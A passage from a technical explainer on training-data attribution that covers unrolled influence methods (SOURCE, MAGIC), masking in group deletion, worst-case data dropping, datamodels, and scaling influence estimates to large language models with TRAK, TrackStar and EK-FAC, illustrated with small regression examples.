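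5. Add the surviving shifts and multiply by the query's gradient.

Over a segment of K steps with step size η, an existing shift in a direction of curvature σ is multiplied by exp(−ηKσ). An example's average gradient in that direction produces a shift within the segment proportional to (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ. For η = 0.1 and K = 100, these formulas give the following values.

| Curvature | Share of an earlier shift that survives | SOURCE multiplier | 1/curvature | 1/(curvature + 0.1) |
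|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.32 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9.52 | 100 | 9.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | Undefined | 10 |

Later training almost erases an earlier shift where the curvature is high and preserves it where the curvature is low. The table also suggests a damping constant of 1/(ηK), here 0.1, because an influence function with that constant has nearly the same multiplier as SOURCE. In this derivation, damping represents the limited time that training had to move in flat directions. An ordinary damped influence function is approximately SOURCE with a single segment.

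With C checkpoints, SOURCE takes about C times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment, so the amount of computation depends on the number of segments instead.

Bae, Lin and colleagues compared SOURCE with influence functions, TracIn and two other methods on regression, image, text and language-modelling tasks. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE had the highest linear datamodelling scores on every task. When they averaged each method over ten models, SOURCE led on every task except CIFAR-10. Its advantage was clearer for networks trained for only three passes over data with many wrong labels or values. On these networks, TracIn did better than influence functions, reversing the usual order, and SOURCE did better than both. Documentation for the attribution library Bergson, in *SOURCE (Approximate Unrolling)*,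 describes SOURCE as somewhat more accurate than influence functions computed from one checkpoint and somewhat less accurate than MAGIC.

### Influence at different stages

The direction of an example's influence can change during training. In the taxi model at w = 0, a small step on either ride also improves the prediction for the other, because a larger w fits both better. Between w = 2 and w = 3, a larger w fits the short ride better but the long ride worse, so a small step on either ride worsens the prediction for the other. A score from the final checkpoint would miss the earlier period when a step on one ride improved both predictions. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* therefore measures influence repeatedly during training.

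The problem becomes more practical when a model is trained in stages on different data. Bae, Lin and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. They asked how the first set affected the final model's performance on the 30-degree digits. An ordinary influence function has to pool the two sets, as if the final model fitted both equally well, although the second stage may have undone part of the first stage's effect. SOURCE calculates the shift from the first stage and then how much of it remains after the second. Even without averaging over models, it usually beat the averaged versions of the other methods in tests of this kind.

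This approach could in principle extend to a language model's pretraining and fine-tuning, but these experiments used small image networks and changed the data only once. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for attribution in large language models, lists newer methods that use the training path. Data value embeddings (2025) approximate how an example's effect passes through later updates, while In-Run Data Shapley assigns credit within one actual training run. AdamW-influence (2026) also accounts for the running averages kept by AdamW, a common training algorithm. An example's gradient enters those averages, so it keeps affecting updates after its own step.

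### MAGIC

MAGIC calculates the derivative of a query through the whole training run exactly. It works backwards.

1. Train the model with all random choices fixed, saving some of the intermediate states.
2. Calculate how sensitive the query is to the final parameters.
3. Go back one step and record how the weight of each example in that batch affected the query through the step.
4. Calculate how sensitive the query is to the parameters before the step.
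5. Repeat to the start of training and add up each example's contributions.

In the taxi run that starts with the short ride, the predicted 10 km fare changes by 10 euros for each unit of w. The long ride's step lowered w by 0.16, so its score is −1.60. That step also shrank any earlier change in w to a fifth of its size, so the final fare changes by only 2 euros for each unit added to w before it. The short ride's step raised w by 0.2, so its score is 0.40, which is correct.

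The REPLAY algorithm saves memory during the backward pass. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to imitation learning, explains that REPLAY rebuilds each missing state by rerunning training from the nearest earlier checkpoint. Ilyas and Engstrom put the total computation for each query at three to five times that of training the model. If that ratio held for the career data, one query would take about as much computation as three to five fine-tuning runs, and a hundred separate queries would take as much as 300 to 500, compared with the 5,900 runs needed to delete each exchange in turn.

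Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) retested MAGIC in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, with 500 queries and 300 retrained models at each removal size. The table gives the average linear datamodelling scores from both papers. "From scratch" means training started from random parameters.

| Test | Model and training | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, from scratch | 0.96 | – |
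| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B on instructions, fine-tuning | 0.97 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, from scratch | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-2-style model on short stories, fine-tuning | 0.995 | 0.996 |

Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed for many queries by running MAGIC on weighted combinations of them. With 50 backward runs instead of 500, their best method scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data removed. It beat the other shortcuts but lost most of MAGIC's accuracy.

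### What MAGIC's accuracy implies

MAGIC still estimates the effect of fully removing examples by extrapolating linearly from a derivative, as existing methods do. In Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 test with 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC reached a correlation of 0.96, while existing methods reached only 0.25. Linear extrapolation therefore cannot account for most of the existing methods' failure in that test.

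Some of the existing methods' apparent error, however, comes from the choice of target rather than from approximation. The test retrained models with the same seed and order, while the existing methods estimate an average effect over seeds. They might do better if scored against averages over many seeds.

The linear approximation adds more error when more data is removed. If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary ones and square them, MAGIC's scores in the retest leave about 17% of the variation on CIFAR-10 unexplained with 1% of the data removed, and about 39% with 5% removed. Because the seed is fixed and the derivative is exact, this unexplained variation comes mainly from curvature in the response to the data weights. Ilyas and Engstrom also saw MAGIC's accuracy decline as they removed more data, up to 20%. The short-story model showed no decline at 5%, perhaps because a short fine-tuning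 run changes a model less than training from scratch.

All these tests removed examples at random. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so a badly wrong score for one unusual image would hardly affect the correlation. High leverage would make MAGIC's estimates inaccurate, as it does with any first-order estimate, including the one for the point at x = 10 in the five-point data. A high correlation on random removals therefore does not guarantee accurate estimates for the few examples that an investigator most wants to remove.

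MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to the data weights, and Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard procedures do not. For the language models, they enlarged a constant in the training algorithm to keep the derivative from growing too large. Another remedy is to start attribution after a few hundred steps of normal training, but this leaves the earliest data without scores. The smoothness requirement helps reconcile MAGIC with the fading that Schioppa and colleagues found, because a derivative that follows the training path can stay accurate to the end of training if the path is smooth enough.

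### Attribution as a change in a distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose a different target, the distribution of models produced by training with random seeds. Distributional attribution predicts how removing an example changes this whole distribution, not just its average. In a small artificial regression, removing one point changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between seeds.

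This offers an explanation for why influence functions can work far from the convex case. Suppose a researcher trains twenty networks from different seeds, then shifts each one by the change its own influence function predicts for removing an example. A shifted network need not match the one that the same seed would produce without the example, but the shifted networks as a group can resemble a group of retrained ones.

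The supporting proof shows that the derivative from unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function, except for a component in completely flat directions. The proof assumes that training runs long enough, with suitably shrinking steps, and settles at a minimum, along with some further conditions. It allows the loss to have many minima. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a network to predict the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

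They also tested the idea on data selection for an image classifier, removing the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images whose removal the scores predicted would most improve the model. On average, accuracy improved more when they chose the images by scores averaged over ten seeds than when they chose them separately for each model, using scores from that model's own seed. This suggests that influence functions predict average effects across runs better than effects on one particular run.

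The proof assumes that the curvature in each direction is either zero or at least some fixed positive amount, but trained networks have many directions with almost no curvature. The proof also describes only how each solution moves, while removing an example might change how often training reaches each kind of solution. If ten of twenty networks would have reached a different kind of solution without the example, slightly shifting the existing twenty would not reveal this.

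## Removing several examples at once

Getting rid of a behaviour usually requires removing many training examples, and most attribution methods estimate the combined effect by adding up the examples' individual scores. This sum can be badly wrong even in least squares, which has only one minimum and an exact formula for the effect of deleting any single example.

Suppose the last of the five observations appears twice, so that x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 10 and y = 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4. The slope is now 0.25. Deleting either copy brings back the five-point data, with a slope of 0.28. Deleting both leaves four points that lie exactly on y = x, with a slope of 1. The two single effects add up to 0.06, but the joint effect is 0.75.

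| Deleted | Residual | Leverage | Slope after deletion | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1.00 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| (2, 2) | −0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| (3, 3) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| (4, 4) | 1.25 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| One copy of (10, 4) | −0.25 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Both copies of (10, 4) | – | – | 1.00 | 46.00 |

Before the duplication, the point at x = 10 had a Cook's distance of 17.25. Now each copy has a Cook's distance of 0.07, because when one is removed, the other keeps the line nearly where it is. If we add the copies one at a time to the first four points, the first copy lowers the slope by 0.72 and the second lowers it by only another 0.03.

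### The group deletion formula

Let S be the set of observations to delete, Xₛ their rows of X, and eₛ their residuals from the full fit. Let Hₛ = Xₛ(X′X)⁻¹Xₛ′ be the part of the hat matrix that belongs to them. Deleting the set changes A = X′X to A − Xₛ′Xₛ. The Woodbury formula extends the Sherman–Morrison shortcut to several rows:

(A − Xₛ′Xₛ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + A⁻¹Xₛ′(I − Hₛ)⁻¹XₛA⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The same substitution as for a single observation then gives

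b − b₋ₛ = (X′X)⁻¹Xₛ′(I − Hₛ)⁻¹eₛ.

For one observation, I − Hₛ is just the number 1 − hᵢ. For several, Hₛ has the leverages on its diagonal and the cross-leverages hᵢⱼ off it. A cross-leverage is the amount by which the fitted value of observation i rises when the observed value of j goes up by 1. With two observations, the first entry of (I − Hₛ)⁻¹eₛ is

((1 − hⱼ)eᵢ + hᵢⱼeⱼ) / ((1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ) − hᵢⱼ²).

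If hᵢⱼ is zero, this reduces to eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), and the effects of removing each observation alone add up exactly to the effect of removing both. Single-case measures use only the diagonal of the hat matrix, so they miss all interactions between observations. For the two copies, the leverages and the cross-leverage are all 0.479. The full formula gives −0.25/0.0417 = −6 for each copy, which is the error in predicting it from the other four points. The diagonal alone gives −0.48, which is the error in predicting one copy from a line fitted with the other still in the data.

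*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) derives the general rule for c identical copies, each with leverage h. Deleting all of them has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of deleting one. For the two copies of (10, 4), the ratio is 25, and it grows without limit as ch approaches 1. Hu and colleagues call this amplification.

Interactions can also make a joint effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects. In the six-point data, deleting (4, 4) raises the slope by 0.019 and deleting one copy of (10, 4) raises it by 0.030. Deleting both raises it by only 0.030, because once the copy is gone, (4, 4) lies at the mean of x and has no effect on the slope. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation when the joint effect is even smaller than the effect of some of the deletions on their own.

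### Masking and swamping

Masking occurs when an influential observation is hidden by others like it. Steiger explains in the lecture notes *Outliers, Leverage, and Influence* that a group of outliers can pull the fitted line so close to itself that none of them looks like an outlier. Swamping is the reverse error, in which the group makes a sound observation look suspicious. Both occur in the six-point data. The point (1, 1) has the largest Cook's distance for a single deletion, even though it agrees perfectly with three other points.

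*Finding and Understanding Influential Sets in Regression* (Brant, 1986) reanalysed a regression of house sale prices on nine variables, such as living space and age. The single-case measures flagged house 27 but gave no sign that houses 9 and 10 mattered together. When Cook's distance was calculated for every pair, those two were the most influential. They were the largest and most expensive houses in the sample, so the fault was probably in the model, whose straight-line relationship may not extend to such houses.

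Checking every group becomes impossible as the groups get larger. The savings data, with 50 countries, contain 1,225 pairs and about 2.1 million sets of five. The 5,900 career exchanges contain 17 million pairs and about 10³¹ sets of ten. Cook and Weisberg found ways to rule out many sets without calculating their influence, but according to Brant, when there were many observations, the search was still feasible only for sets of two or three.

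A complete search would also produce too many results. Most of the influential pairs in the housing data included house 27, which was influential by itself. Brant counts this as swamping too, since one member accounts for the whole set's apparent influence. With the same cutoff, there were 20 influential sets of three and 241 of four. Brant therefore proposed first grouping observations with similar inputs and then measuring each group's influence. This method won't find every influential set, but an analyst can interpret the sets it does find.

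Another response was to delete observations one at a time and recalculate the diagnostics after each deletion, as Belsley, Kuh and Welsch suggested in 1980. This helps only if the first deletion is a good one. In the six-point data, an analyst who always deletes the point with the largest Cook's distance would remove (1, 1) and then (2, 2), leaving both copies in place.

Robust methods fit a line that a minority of observations cannot move far, then flag the observations far from it. The choice of method matters. Minimising the sum of absolute residuals limits the effect of an extreme y value, but it still gives a slope of 0.25 on the six-point data because the copies have too much leverage. Least trimmed squares counts only the smallest squared residuals. Counting four of the six gives the line y = x, leaving both copies with residuals of size 6. This method would fail if the copies outnumbered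 the other points. Steiger advises caution with robust techniques because, in a sense, they define away the problem of outliers by describing a population without extreme cases.

The forward search begins with a small subset that a robust fit suggests is free of outliers. It fits the model to this subset, ranks all the observations by the size of their residuals, and refits to those with the smallest residuals, using one more observation than before. It repeats this until every observation is included. Outliers tend to enter last, and the analyst watches for sudden changes in the fit. In the six-point data, the slope stays at 1 for the first four points, falls to 0.28 when the first copy enters, and ends at 0.25.

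### When summed scores rank groups correctly

Influence functions often rank groups of examples well in practice, even though they add up the estimates for individual examples, and masking should in principle make such sums useless. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using logistic regressions on five data sets that covered hospital readmissions, spam, photographs, handwritten digits, and links between chemicals and diseases. From each data set they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups were random, and others consisted of examples that shared a feature, a class or a similar gradient, or that had high estimated influence on one test input.

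The actual change after retraining without each group of examples was compared with the sum of its examples' scores. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, although the sums usually understated the effects, often by a lot. Some of the correlation probably comes from the hundredfold range of group sizes, since larger groups tend to have both larger sums and larger effects.

Summed scores also worked for groups that arise naturally. In a data set of sentence pairs written by paid workers, Koh and colleagues added up the scores of each worker's examples and compared the sums with the effects of removing those examples and retraining. The rank correlations were 0.77 to 0.86. When they removed all 35,000 examples by the most prolific worker and retrained, the model's overall test performance got worse, as the sum had predicted.

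Koh and colleagues also proved that these results need not hold in general. When the removed examples are all copies of one example, their actual effect is roughly the first-order sum divided by 1 minus their combined leverage. If this divisor differs between groups, the first-order sums can rank the groups wrongly as well as get the sizes of their effects wrong. Koh and colleagues built artificial data in which the predicted and actual effects were only weakly related, and other artificial data in which some predictions had the wrong sign. Their experiments on real data sets therefore show only that masking did not dominate in those data sets, and they left open whether the same would be true of neural networks.

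A natural improvement is to keep more terms. The inverse in the group formula can be written as a series,

(I − Hₛ)⁻¹ = I + Hₛ + Hₛ² + …,

and the first-order sum keeps only I. The next term brings in the cross-leverages. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, developed a second-order estimate of this kind for general models. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, it raised the correlation with retraining by more than 55% when they removed half of the training data. The gain was small for small random groups, but at least 15% for groups of images of the same digit, which resemble each other more.

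On a network with two hidden layers, neither the first-order nor the second-order estimate correlated significantly with the results of retraining. Adding a second term is also far from enough when masking is strong. On the duplicated data, the first-order sum predicts a slope of 0.28 with both copies removed, and the two-term series predicts 0.31. The formula of Basu and colleagues, which also shifts the removed weight to the remaining examples, predicts 0.34. The series would need 17 terms to recover half of the true change.

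### Worst-case data dropping

Economists have used summed influence to ask how few observations they could drop to overturn a finding. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, rank observations by their influence on the result, drop the most influential ones, and rerun the analysis. They reversed several results from prominent economics studies by dropping less than 1% of the sample, including some results with small standard errors. In a trial of small loans with more than 16,500 households, dropping 15 households produced a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

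This does not show that the original finding was wrong. Broderick, Giordano and Meager chose the households for their effect on the result, and data lost at random would almost never include all of them. But a policymaker who wants to apply the finding elsewhere should know that it depends on so few households.

A reversal in the second analysis is conclusive, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence, because masking may have hidden the observations that matter. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for such failures in ordinary least squares. In one test, 1,000 points followed a line with a slope of about −1, and a cluster of ten lay far to the right and above it. The fitted slope was 0.52 with all the data and −0.99 without the cluster. Selecting points by their summed influence scores gave a mixture from both groups, and dropping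 those points did not change the slope's sign. Using the exact effect of each single deletion instead of the scores failed in the same way.

Huang and colleagues found the same failure in real data. In a dataset of 65,539 measurements of gene activity in the mouse brain, dropping a particular 172 measurements changes the sign of the relationship between two genes. Both summing methods failed to reverse the sign, even when allowed to drop 656. In a sample of 340 house sales, which they had thinned for the test, dropping three houses reversed the estimated effect of pool size on price, but both methods missed those houses.

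Greedy deletion drops the observation whose removal moves the result furthest in a chosen direction, refits, and repeats. It found the right observations in every case. The choice of direction matters, as the six-point data show. Greedy deletion aimed at raising the slope removes one copy and then the other, whereas deletion by Cook's distance removes sound points. But the success rate on real data is somewhat inflated, because Huang and colleagues could include a data set only if at least one method had found a small set of observations whose removal reversed the result, so a case in which every method fails would have been left out.

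Hu and colleagues studied the harder task of finding the set of a given size with the largest effect, and proved that greedy deletion can fail. In their example, one pair of identical points has large residuals and the largest single effects, while another pair has higher leverage and a larger joint effect. Ranking the points once selects the first pair. Refitting after each deletion doesn't help, because the first step removes a point from the wrong pair and the method never puts it back. Refitting does solve some cases of cancellation, since after the first deletion the scores show which further deletions would undo its effect. In tests on concrete strength, artificial waveforms and handwritten digits, refitting gave larger average effects than a single ranking at every set size. The two papers' results are compatible, since a method can miss the most influential set and still find one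 that reverses the conclusion.

Greedy deletion is hard to use on large models because it refits the model after each removal. In a test by Huang and colleagues with 75,000 observations and 50 variables, summed influence took 0.03 seconds and greedy deletion took 76 seconds. Removing a fifth of the career data by greedy deletion would take 1,180 fine-tuning runs, one after another.

### Two newer corrections

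The rescaled influence functions of Rubinstein and Hopkins also fail on the duplicated point. In least squares, they sum the exact effects of deleting each point alone, so they predict a slope of 0.31 after both copies are removed, when the actual slope is 1. The failures that Huang and colleagues found for exact single deletions therefore also apply to rescaled influence functions.

Rubinstein and Hopkins's accuracy guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that different examples affect the curvature in nearly unrelated directions. In least squares, this means that every cross-leverage is small. The assumption is reasonable for random inputs with many features but false for duplicates. A single Newton step for the whole group would include the cross-leverages and give the correct slope of 1, but it needs a new matrix inverse for every group.

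Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, take a different approach. They keep the first-order estimate of how far the parameters move, but allow for curvature in the query. If uᵢ is the inverse Hessian times the gradient of example i, N is the number of training examples, and Q_f is the Hessian of the query, their estimate of the effect of removing a group adds

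(1/2N²) Σ uᵢ′Q_f uⱼ

to the usual sum, with i and j running over all members of the group. A pair of examples that push the parameters in similar directions contributes a positive amount.

They retrained small models without groups of similar examples in six settings. Their estimates of the change in average test loss had the highest rank correlation in all six, up to 0.67 higher than that of the first-order sum. One likely reason is that a trained model's average test loss has a small gradient, so much of the change comes from the curvature.

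However, the correction does not remove masking. A regression slope is linear in the coefficients, so Q_f is zero and the estimate for the duplicated pair stays at 0.28. With a curved query, the extra term is nonzero, but it is still computed from the first-order parameter shift, which is 24 times too small for this pair.

The new term is more clearly useful for choosing data to add, where redundancy has the opposite effect. Two near-duplicates may each look very helpful, but the second adds little once the model has the first, so the sum of their scores overstates their joint benefit. Choosing a group by its members' individual scores can therefore do worse than choosing at random. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, chosen separately for each of seven tasks. The average score was 63.0 with a random choice, 57.3 with the highest first-order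 scores, and 66.9 with their method, which penalises candidates that resemble those already chosen. First-order selection fell furthest behind random selection on school mathematics problems, scoring 19 compared with 47.

### Datamodels

All these methods start from one trained model and predict what would happen if the data changed. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, instead train many models on random subsets of the data and learn the relationship directly. For a chosen test input, each trained model provides one observation. The explanatory variables are a list of zeros and ones that record which training examples the subset included, and the outcome is the model's output on the test input. A linear regression then fits

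output ≈ w₀ + w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ,

where aⱼ is 1 if the subset included example j and 0 otherwise. The coefficient wⱼ is the attribution score of that example.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues used subsets containing half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They then tested the predictions on new subsets. For each new subset, they trained 100 models and averaged the outputs to reduce the noise from random seeds. Predicted and actual outputs matched almost perfectly, even for individual test images. So the output of a deep network can be close to linear in the choice of training data, at least for random subsets of this size. However, fitting a regression with 50,000 coefficients requires at least 50,000 trained models unless a penalty or some other constraint is added.

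The linear form assumes that including an example changes the output by the same amount whatever else is in the subset. Where that is false, the coefficient is the example's average effect over the subsets. Suppose the first four points of the six-point data are always present and each copy of (10, 4) has an even chance of inclusion. The slope is 1 with neither copy, 0.28 with one and 0.25 with both. Each copy gets a coefficient of −0.375, the average of its effect when the other copy is absent (−0.72) and when it is present (−0.03).

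The two coefficients add up to −0.75, which is exactly the joint effect. The datamodel reveals the pair's masked influence because a quarter of the subsets contain neither copy, but it greatly overstates the effect of deleting just one copy from the full data.

The result depends on how much data the subsets leave out. If each copy had a 95% chance of inclusion, its coefficient would be only −0.06. With twenty copies and a 50% chance for each, only about one subset in a million would contain none of them, and all twenty coefficients would be close to zero. A good fit on random subsets doesn't rule out this problem, because those subsets almost never leave out every copy. Hu and colleagues also question the linear datamodelling score, because a high score may partly reflect a good match to the assumption that effects add up.

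### Near-duplicates in large text collections

Web text is highly repetitive. Sites copy news reports, licences, quotations and product descriptions from one another, and thousands of independent writers state the same facts. Developers usually filter out exact and near-exact copies, but a paraphrase or translation can pass the filter and teach the model much the same thing. Masking is therefore normal for anything a model could have learned from many texts, but not for things that only one or a few documents could have taught it.

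The earlier example of an input at right angles to all the others shows how large the error can become. With c copies of the input and a penalty of λ = 0.01, the model's prediction is c/(c + λ) times the observed value.

| Copies | Share reproduced | Drop after deleting one | Sum of the single drops | Drop after deleting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.995 |
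| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

With a hundred copies, the sum of the exact effects of deleting each copy alone is about ten thousand times too small. These numbers are only an illustration, because a language model is not a linear regression and near-duplicates are not identical. But the mechanism requires only that the model can learn from the remaining texts what it would have learned from the deleted one.

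When an example's leave-one-out effect is near zero, the model may have learned nothing from it, or may have learned something that other examples would also have taught it. The second explanation could easily apply to the career exchanges, because one model wrote them all to the same specification. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to remove the similar examples together. Brant's advice to form the groups first and then measure their influence applies here, but similar wording is an imperfect guide to which texts teach a model the same thing.

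## Computing scores for models with billions of parameters

Computing an exact score for even one training text of a large language model requires a matrix too large for any computer to store, whether or not the score accounts for near-duplicates. Every practical method replaces this matrix with something smaller, which loses some information.

### One score from start to finish

Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced how a model with 52 billion parameters completed the prompt "The first President of the United States was". One such text describes George Washington's Thanksgiving proclamation of 1789. The following steps give its score, apart from the sign.

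1. Compute the gradient of the query, here the log-probability of "George Washington" after the prompt.
2. Multiply this gradient by the inverse curvature.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the Thanksgiving text.
4. Take the inner product of the two results by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other candidate texts and sort them by score.

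Applying the inverse curvature to the text's gradient instead would give the same score, but it would take more work because there are usually far more texts than queries.

Step 2 is impossible to carry out literally. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a gradient takes up 28 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and the full Hessian would take up about 196 million terabytes. As Zhu and Cangelosi note, the number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 11 million years to invert this Hessian.

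LiSSA, the iterative method that Koh and Liang used, never builds the matrix. It starts from the query's gradient v and repeatedly computes

rⱼ = v + (I − αM)rⱼ₋₁,

where M is the damped curvature and α is a step size. The results approach M⁻¹v/α. With α = 1 and v = 1, a direction with a curvature of 0.5 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. A direction with a curvature of 0.01 should reach 100, but after 100 rounds it has reached only 64. Each round takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Accurate results often need thousands of rounds, and every query starts again from the beginning.

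Step 3 also takes a lot of computation, since computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues first tried scoring only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this missed related texts that used different words. They then tried computing each training gradient once and comparing it with many queries. They compressed the processed query gradients to matrices of rank 32 so that hundreds fitted in memory, then scanned at least 10 million texts, which was still only a fraction of the corpus.

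### An error times an input

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector a by a weight matrix W. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is ga′, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output.

In the last layer, the softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities, and g is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others. The gradient is therefore an error times an input, as in least squares, where it is −xᵢeᵢ. With the same input, the gradient is roughly a hundred times as large when the model assigned the actual token a probability of 0.01 as when it assigned 0.99.

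A large score can therefore come from a badly predicted example, an unusual input, or both. As with leverage in regression, whether an input is unusual depends on the other data, which enter the score through the inverse curvature. In earlier layers, g combines the output errors passed back through the network, so it resembles a residual less closely.

For two tokens, the inner product of their gradients in a layer is (a₁′a₂)(g₁′g₂), the similarity of their inputs times the similarity of their errors. For longer texts, it is the sum of this product over all pairs of tokens, one from each text. Liu and colleagues use this identity to compare gradients without building them. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the input vectors a and error vectors g for a 512-token text contain 4.2 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the gradient. The result is exact, but for texts longer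 than 2,048 tokens the full gradient takes less space.

### Gradient similarity and random projection

Gradient similarity skips step 2. This is equivalent to replacing the curvature with the identity matrix, which ignores how strongly the other data constrain the parameters. In a model with 810 million parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that the texts with the highest inner products had no noticeable relation to the query. When they corrected for curvature, the top texts clearly shared words with the query.

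Random projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to reduce it to k numbers, each a random mixture of all the original entries. This approximately preserves the inner products between gradients. For two gradients of norm one, the typical error is about 1/√k, or 0.004 for k = 65,536, so similarities weaker than this are hard to distinguish from noise.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, combined projection with the regression formula. They treat a trained classifier as linear around its current parameters, which turns it into a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output. After projecting these gradients to k numbers, they compute the score

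φ(z)′(Φ′Φ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Here φ(z) and φᵢ are the projected gradients for the query z and training example i, Φ is the matrix whose rows are the φᵢ, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer for example i. In least squares, the first-order effect of observation i on the prediction at z is z′(X′X)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ. The score has the same form, with 1 − pᵢ in place of the residual eᵢ.

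Park and colleagues started from the Newton step for logistic regression but dropped its divisor, 1 − hᵢ, because it made little difference in their tests. Projection may partly explain this. In k dimensions, the leverages of n examples add up to at most k, so the average leverage is small when k is much smaller than n. An example with high leverage in the full network can therefore have low leverage after projection.

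TRAK also averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, partly to deal with duplicates, and sets small scores to zero.

### TrackStar

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) scored all 365 million passages used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, processes the gradients of passages and queries in the same way.

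1. Divide each entry by its typical size during training, which the training algorithm already records.
2. Project the result to 65,536 numbers.
3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is the gradient autocorrelation matrix, the sum of each projected gradient times its own transpose.
4. Scale the result to length one.

TrackStar scores a passage against a query by taking the inner product of their projected gradients. The passages' projected gradients take up 87 terabytes and can be reused for any later query, whereas the full gradients would take up about 12 million terabytes. To project a gradient matrix, TrackStar multiplies it by a small random matrix on each side. Reducing a 4,096 by 4,096 gradient to 64 by 64 this way takes about 524,000 random numbers, whereas flattening the gradient and projecting it with a single matrix would take 69 billion.

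Besides the detail lost in projection, the autocorrelation matrix R distorts the curvature. In least squares, R would be the sum of eᵢ²xᵢxᵢ′, where eᵢ is the residual, while the Hessian is the sum of xᵢxᵢ′. An example that the model fits perfectly therefore contributes nothing to R, even if it strongly constrains the parameters. TRAK avoids this by using gradients of the model's output instead of the loss.

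TrackStar also mixes the queries' gradients into R. This reduces the weight of whatever all the queries share, such as the wording "is located in the following country". But a passage's score for one query then depends on which other queries the researcher includes.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) simplifies the curvature and leaves the gradients at full size. It first ignores curvature between layers. For one linear layer and one token per example, the Gauss–Newton matrix is then the average of aa′ ⊗ gg′. The Kronecker product A ⊗ S replaces each entry of A with that entry times S. We compute g using a token sampled from the model's predictions, because using the actual token would give a different matrix.

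K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

E[aa′ ⊗ gg′] ≈ E[aa′] ⊗ E[gg′] = A ⊗ S.

The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. If V is the layer's part of the query gradient, arranged in the shape of W, step 2 becomes

S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the exact matrix would take about 1.1 million gigabytes, while A and S together take 0.13.

The K-FAC approximation is exact if the squared inputs and squared errors are unrelated. Suppose a layer has one weight and processes two equally common tokens. The first has an input of 2 and an error of 0.1, and the second has an input of 0.1 and an error of 2. The average squared gradient is 0.04. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 2.005, by the average squared error, also 2.005, and gets 4.02. This curvature estimate is about a hundred times too large, so without damping the influence score is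 about a hundred times too small.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one. With a single weight, this gives the correct 0.04. With many weights, EK-FAC still leaves out curvature between these directions and between layers. For a square layer, it stores about three times as many numbers as the layer has weights.

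In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied was an image model with 300 million. They covered only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, as fixed. They checked their scores against the proximal Bregman response function instead of against retrained models. EK-FAC matched this function better than gradient similarity did. It was about as accurate as LiSSA and took far less time.

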